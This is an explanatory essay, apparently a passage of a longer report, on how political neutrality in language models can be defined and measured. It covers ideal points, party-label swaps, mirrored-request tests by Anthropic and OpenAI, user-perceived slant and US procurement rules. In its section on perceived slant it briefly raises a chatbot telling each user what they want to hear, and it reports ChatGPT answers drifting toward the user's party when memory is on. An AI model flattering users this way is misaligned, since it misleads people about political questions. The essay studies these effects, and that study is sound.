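A successful probe shows that the model represents the difference between liberal and conservative legislators. It doesn't show the model's own political position, because the same model produces a liberal reading when the prompt names Bernie Sanders and a conservative one when it names Mitch McConnell. ChatGPT's ability to rank senators likewise reflects knowledge of their politics, which a reporter can have whatever her own views.

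To study the model's own slant, researchers would have to apply the probe to ordinary questions that name no politician. Even then, a conservative score could mean that the reply either takes a conservative position or explains one to a user who asked.

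## What "neutral" could mean in measurable terms

An ideal point shows where a model stands relative to legislators or voters, but not where it ought to stand. Zero on an estimated scale is only a convention, so neutrality has to be defined separately. There are at least eight candidate definitions. In the table, x is the model's position from left to right.

| Standard | The model passes when | Evidence needed |
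|---|---|---|
| Median voter | x = the median voter's position | A representative survey |
| Median legislator | x = the median member's position | Roll calls |
| Midpoint between the parties | x = (left party's average + right party's average)/2 | Positions of both parties' members or supporters |
| Equal agreement | Share of votes with the left = share with the right | Items on which the parties disagree |
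| Swapped party labels | Its answer stays the same whichever party's name is on a proposal | The same proposals under different names |
| Mirrored requests | It helps equally well with opposite requests | Pairs of requests and a grader |
| Perceived slant | Ratings from users of the two parties average to zero | Ratings by people from both parties |
| Declining to take sides | Share of answers that favour a side = 0 | Open-ended answers and a rule for what counts as favouring |

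### The centre of the voters and the centre of the parties

On Aldahoul and colleagues' survey scale, the average strong Democrat is at 0, the average strong Republican is at 1, and the median voter is near 0.30. The midpoint between the parties is 0.50, which is to the right of the median voter, so a model can't be neutral by both standards. Better measurement can't remove this conflict, because the average strong Republican is further from the median voter on these questions than the average strong Democrat is, both overall and on each of the eight issues in the 2022 survey.

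The median voter's position can be defended in theory as the political centre. If voters differ along one dimension and each prefers the nearer of two positions, no other position can beat it in a majority vote. A referendum shows the median participant's answer, because that participant is on the winning side. By this measure, GPT-5.4 was almost perfectly neutral in Barmettler's Swiss study, though it had probably memorized the referendum results.

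If neutrality means matching the median voter, the neutral position changes with public opinion. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and about 70% did in the early 2020s. A model that matched the median voter would have opposed it in 1996 and would support it now, and many people on both sides would object to calling both answers neutral.

The midpoint between the parties moves whenever either party does, so one party could pull the neutral position towards itself by becoming more extreme. For example, if the average strong Republican moved from 1.0 to 1.4 while everyone else stayed in place, the midpoint would move from 0.5 to 0.7. In a country with six or eight parties, researchers also have to decide which parties to average and whether to weight them by size.

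The median legislator can jump from one party to the other after a close election. Suppose a House of 435 members has 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats, and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican. The median is the 218th member from the left, who is the third most moderate Republican. If the Democrats then gain five seats, the median becomes the third most moderate Democrat. A language model that scored between those two members would go from left of centre to right of centre, even though its answers had not changed.

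Equal agreement with both sides, a measure of neutrality that seems to need no scale, depends on which proposals reach a vote. Suppose a right-wing majority puts forward 100 bills that the left always opposes. On the survey's scale from 0 to 1, 70 have a cutpoint at 0.7 and 30 at 0.4. A perfectly consistent respondent at 0.5 rejects the 70 and accepts the 30, so it agrees with the left 70% of the time despite being exactly between the parties. A model can also reach 50% agreement without having any position, as in the earlier examples of coin-tossers and habitual yes-voters.

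### Precedents from the news media

Political scientists faced the same problem when they measured newspapers and broadcasters. *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), by Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo, used the average member of Congress as its standard of neutrality. Groseclose and Milyo counted how often news outlets cited various think tanks and policy groups, and how often members of Congress cited the same groups in speeches. An outlet that cited the groups in the same proportions as legislators with a given Americans for Democratic Action score received that score. Nearly all the outlets scored to the left of the average member of Congress.

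The calculation puts journalists and legislators on one scale, but it assumes that a citation means the same thing in both settings. The American Civil Liberties Union scored near the centre, partly because the Republican senator Mitch McConnell often cited its opposition to a campaign finance law. A reporter may cite a group because it has the best data. Someone who accepted every score could still reject the conclusion of liberal bias by choosing a centre other than that of Congress.

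Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn (2008) avoided some of these problems in *Measuring Explicit Political Positions of Media*. They collected more than 1,500 editorials in which 25 newspapers took positions on 495 Supreme Court cases, then used an item response model to place the newspapers on the same scale as the justices. An editorial that endorses a ruling resembles a vote much more than a citation does. Their method locates a newspaper between particular justices, and readers can decide whether that position is neutral. Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison of language models with justices follows the same logic.

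### Which country and year

The political centre would be different in nearly every country. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a project in which six models generated about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. Researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards a proposal and compared it with the parties' positions in the 2026 election campaign. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender.

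This is consistent with the American survey, in which every model was on the Democratic side. A model that supports tax-funded healthcare for everyone agrees with all the main parties in Sweden but takes a left-wing position in the United States. The tasks also differed, since the Swedish texts could be neutral and the American survey forced a choice. So the two studies can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the country.

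A company that wanted its model to match the median voter everywhere would have to vary the model's answers from country to country, and perhaps between states or congressional districts. Using one country's centre for everyone avoids this, but users elsewhere would then get answers centred on another country's politics.

The year matters because a model's weights stay fixed while voters change. If the median voter moved from 0.30 to 0.40, a model that had been at the median would now be 0.10 to its left. A claim of neutrality therefore has to specify a date as well as a place, and someone has to repeat the measurement as voters change.

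### Questions of fact

Parties sometimes disagree about facts, such as whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. A model that answered at the midpoint between the parties on these questions would be wrong. Suppose a test has 100 questions on which the parties disagree, 20 of them factual, and the evidence supports the left's answer to all 20. A model that answers those correctly and splits evenly on the other 80 agrees with the left 60% of the time, so its accuracy on the factual questions makes it look biased.

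Researchers can reduce the problem by scoring factual questions for accuracy and leaving them out of the political scale. They should include facts that are inconvenient for each party, because a model could be accurate only when the truth suits one side. Separating facts from values is harder when a question involves both. For example, whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on whether doing so reduces employment, a factual question with disputed evidence, and partly on whether the gain in pay is worth the lost jobs, which is a value judgment. On disputed factual questions, researchers can check whether the model expresses as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants, whichever party that helps.

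### Swapping the party label

A different approach leaves the model's own position aside and checks whether it judges the same proposal differently when another party puts it forward. Chen and colleagues asked models to vote on each motion with no party named, then again with the name of every party in that parliament in turn. Their Entity Bias Index is:

EBI = 100% × average of (vote with the party's name − vote with no name)

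A vote for a motion counts as 1 and a vote against as 0. Suppose a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named. When the prompt attributes all 100 motions to one right-wing party, the model switches 20 votes from for to against and 5 from against to for. The index for that party is (5 − 20)/100, or −15%.

In all three countries, the clearest pattern was that models supported motions less when they were attributed to right-wing parties. These included the PVV and Forum for Democracy in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and PP and Vox in Spain. The effect was especially strong for GPT-4o mini. Increases in support were generally smaller and less related to the parties' politics. Llama 2's support rose for motions attributed to many parties, and in Spain both Llama 2's and Falcon3-7B's support rose for every party. Mistral-7B's support fell for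 nearly every Norwegian party, left or right.

Part of the difference between losses and gains may come from the model's starting point. If a model supports 80% of motions when no party is named, its index can rise by at most 20 points but fall by 80. That can't explain why right-wing parties lose the most, because the starting point is the same for every party. The evidence that these models responded to right-wing names is therefore fairly good, although most of the models are small and old. Subtracting the index for a right-wing party from the index for a left-wing one would remove the effect of naming any party at all.

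A net index can hide changes that cancel out. If adding the party name changes ten votes in each direction on 100 motions, the index is zero even though a fifth of the votes changed. Chen and colleagues show positive and negative changes separately, which makes such cases visible. The Spanish model Aguila-7B had changes in both directions for most of the same parties.

This test doesn't measure a model's political position. A model that supported every left-wing proposal and opposed every right-wing one would still pass, with a score of zero for all parties, if it ignored their names. Failing can also be reasonable, because a party's name can clarify the aim of a vague motion.

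### Mirrored requests and the companies' own tests

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests whether a model gives equally good help to people on opposite sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests, with nine types of task on each of 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of a Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an essay in favour of a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

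| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The comparison between companies isn't quite fair because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with the system prompts from their public products, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Claude's system prompt included instructions to behave in ways Anthropic considers even-handed, and the company acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably affect the results.

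The score also doesn't show which side the failures favour. If 94% means that 81 of the 1,350 pairs failed, all 81 could favour the left, or about half could favour each side. Only the first case would be a political slant. Publishing the number of failures that favour each side would fix this without new data.

When Anthropic checked the grading with other models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements, compared with 85% among people in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Two graders can therefore agree on most pairs and still differ on whether avoiding one side's request is a failure.

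Newer Claude models score higher. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handedness scores of 99% in October 2026. The site ran a different test of its own on Haiku and Sonnet, in which a judge from another company passed 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%, so the result supports a high score but can't confirm 99%.

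OpenAI uses a broader standard. The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. The company's principle is that a model may mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should not change with the slant of the question. A grading model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

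- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
- covering one side of a legitimate dispute more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Strongly charged liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so the scale has no demonstrated neutral point. It can show that one version is better than another by OpenAI's rules, but not how far either is from neutral.

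OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most replies have nothing to do with politics. About 3.5% of the real conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues used were political. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, fewer than three political replies in 1,000 would show signs of bias. Aldahoul and colleagues' judges labelled 19% of the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies liberal or conservative. The models differ, but a gap this large probably also reflects different definitions of slant.

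Both companies use language models as graders, and these models may misplace the political centre. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Anthropic's method is less exposed to this error because its grader compares two answers with each other, not with an assumed centre.

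### Slant that users perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) measured neutrality by how people perceived models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they showed 10,007 Americans anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 evaluations from head-to-head comparisons. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

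The most informative result is that respondents from both parties saw a Democratic slant. Partisans often see balanced coverage as hostile to their own side. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same news reports about a massacre in Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers, and each group thought the reports favoured the other. If this bias alone explained the perceived slant, Democrats would have seen a Republican one, so something in the answers probably caused it.

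Perception is an imperfect standard. Readers may mistake an accurate but unwelcome fact for slant, and they may miss an omission if they don't know the subject. A chatbot could also earn good ratings by telling each user what they want to hear. Adding an instruction to be neutral reduced perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, so this standard is useful to a company that wants to improve its product. Nobody has shown that the same instruction would move a model's ideal point.

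### Declining to take sides

A model might seem neutral if it never recommends a candidate or policy. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested this with 160 ChatGPT users in five American states just before the 2026 midterms. The users asked the same questions in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two judge models, which didn't know which answers were personalised, rated the answers' slant on a seven-point scale.

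ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But with memory on, its answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. The results are preliminary and the effect is small, but they show that an answer can favour a side without recommending it, which a count of recommendations would miss.

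A model that declines by default may have a strong lean when forced to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test in which the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

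Both results can be right, because a forced choice can reveal a lean that ordinary users rarely encounter. An earlier version of Grok also passed 96% of Anthropic's mirrored pairs. A model can probably write equally good essays for both parties and still nearly always pick the same party when forced to choose, but nobody has given both tests to the same version of Grok.

The standards also differ on whether refusing to answer is good. OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, and Anthropic records refusals as a separate problem. Coding refusals as the midpoint, by contrast, scores them as centrist, which counts in the model's favor.

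### Whether neutrality is a sensible aim

Aldahoul and colleagues take the strictest view. Because neutrality has no agreed definition, they report only where models stand relative to people. This keeps a value judgement out of the measurement, so people who disagree about the right centre can use the same results. But a company still has to decide how its model should answer, and it can't tell from a score of 0.10 alone whether to change the model.

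*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (Fisher et al., 2025) argues that approximations are worth pursuing even though complete neutrality is impossible. It proposes eight techniques, which include refusing, presenting several reasonable viewpoints, being open about a model's biases and offering users a variety of models. The argument depends on neutrality being a matter of degree. A model that helps both parties equally is more neutral in that respect than one that doesn't, even if it leans left when forced to choose. This is a sensible basis for improving a product, but it doesn't produce a single ranking of models, because a change that improves one approximation can worsen another. For instance, a model that refuses more often has fewer chances to present several viewpoints.

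Others would define neutrality as representing a range of views instead of finding a centre. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes models that present the spectrum of reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a chosen perspective, and models whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. The last kind is easy to measure. If 60% of voters support a policy, the model should support it in about 60% of its answers, whereas a model that matched the median voter would support it every time. A model that presents a spectrum could be tested by the share of the main viewpoints it includes, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable enough to count.

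Pluralism could also come from competition between models. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall considers the possibility that companies might offer models with different, well-informed political views, and warns that the alternative is a media system controlled by a few billionaires. Every model in the American survey leaned Democratic overall, which suggests the market doesn't yet offer much variety.

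Choosing a measure of neutrality is often easier for a particular use than in general. Mirrored requests are a good test of a writing assistant, because users supply the opinions themselves. Swapping party labels suits a program that summarises or assesses proposals. If people ask a chatbot what they should think, its position relative to voters and how often it volunteers a position matter more.

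### What US government buyers require

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral, but has not chosen a numerical standard for neutrality. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two principles for these models. "Truth-seeking" means accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

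*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how to apply the principles. New contracts must include terms on compliance, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics, but OMB sets no passing score. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and it isn't binding for national security systems.

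These rules concern the developer's intentions and openness more than the model's position. An unintended leftward lean might not break the rule on built-in judgements, though it could still conflict with the general demand for neutral tools. Deliberately training a model to match the median voter might count as building in a political judgement. Hall's objection that the administration hadn't explained how to define or measure ideological bias still largely applies.

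Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the OMB memo to its own contracts in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its buyers standard contract language on 20 October and told them compliance was mandatory.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, moved away from the neutrality wording. Its March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles, and its June draft required them to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. After industry objected, the final version mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an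 AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It instead calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from the normal regulations. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The GSA clause still lets the government run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases the bias of a model's output. If a contractor moved its model from 0.50 to 0.30 on the survey scale, the model would shift from the midpoint between the parties to the median voter's position, and the contractor would have to decide whether the change increased or reduced bias.
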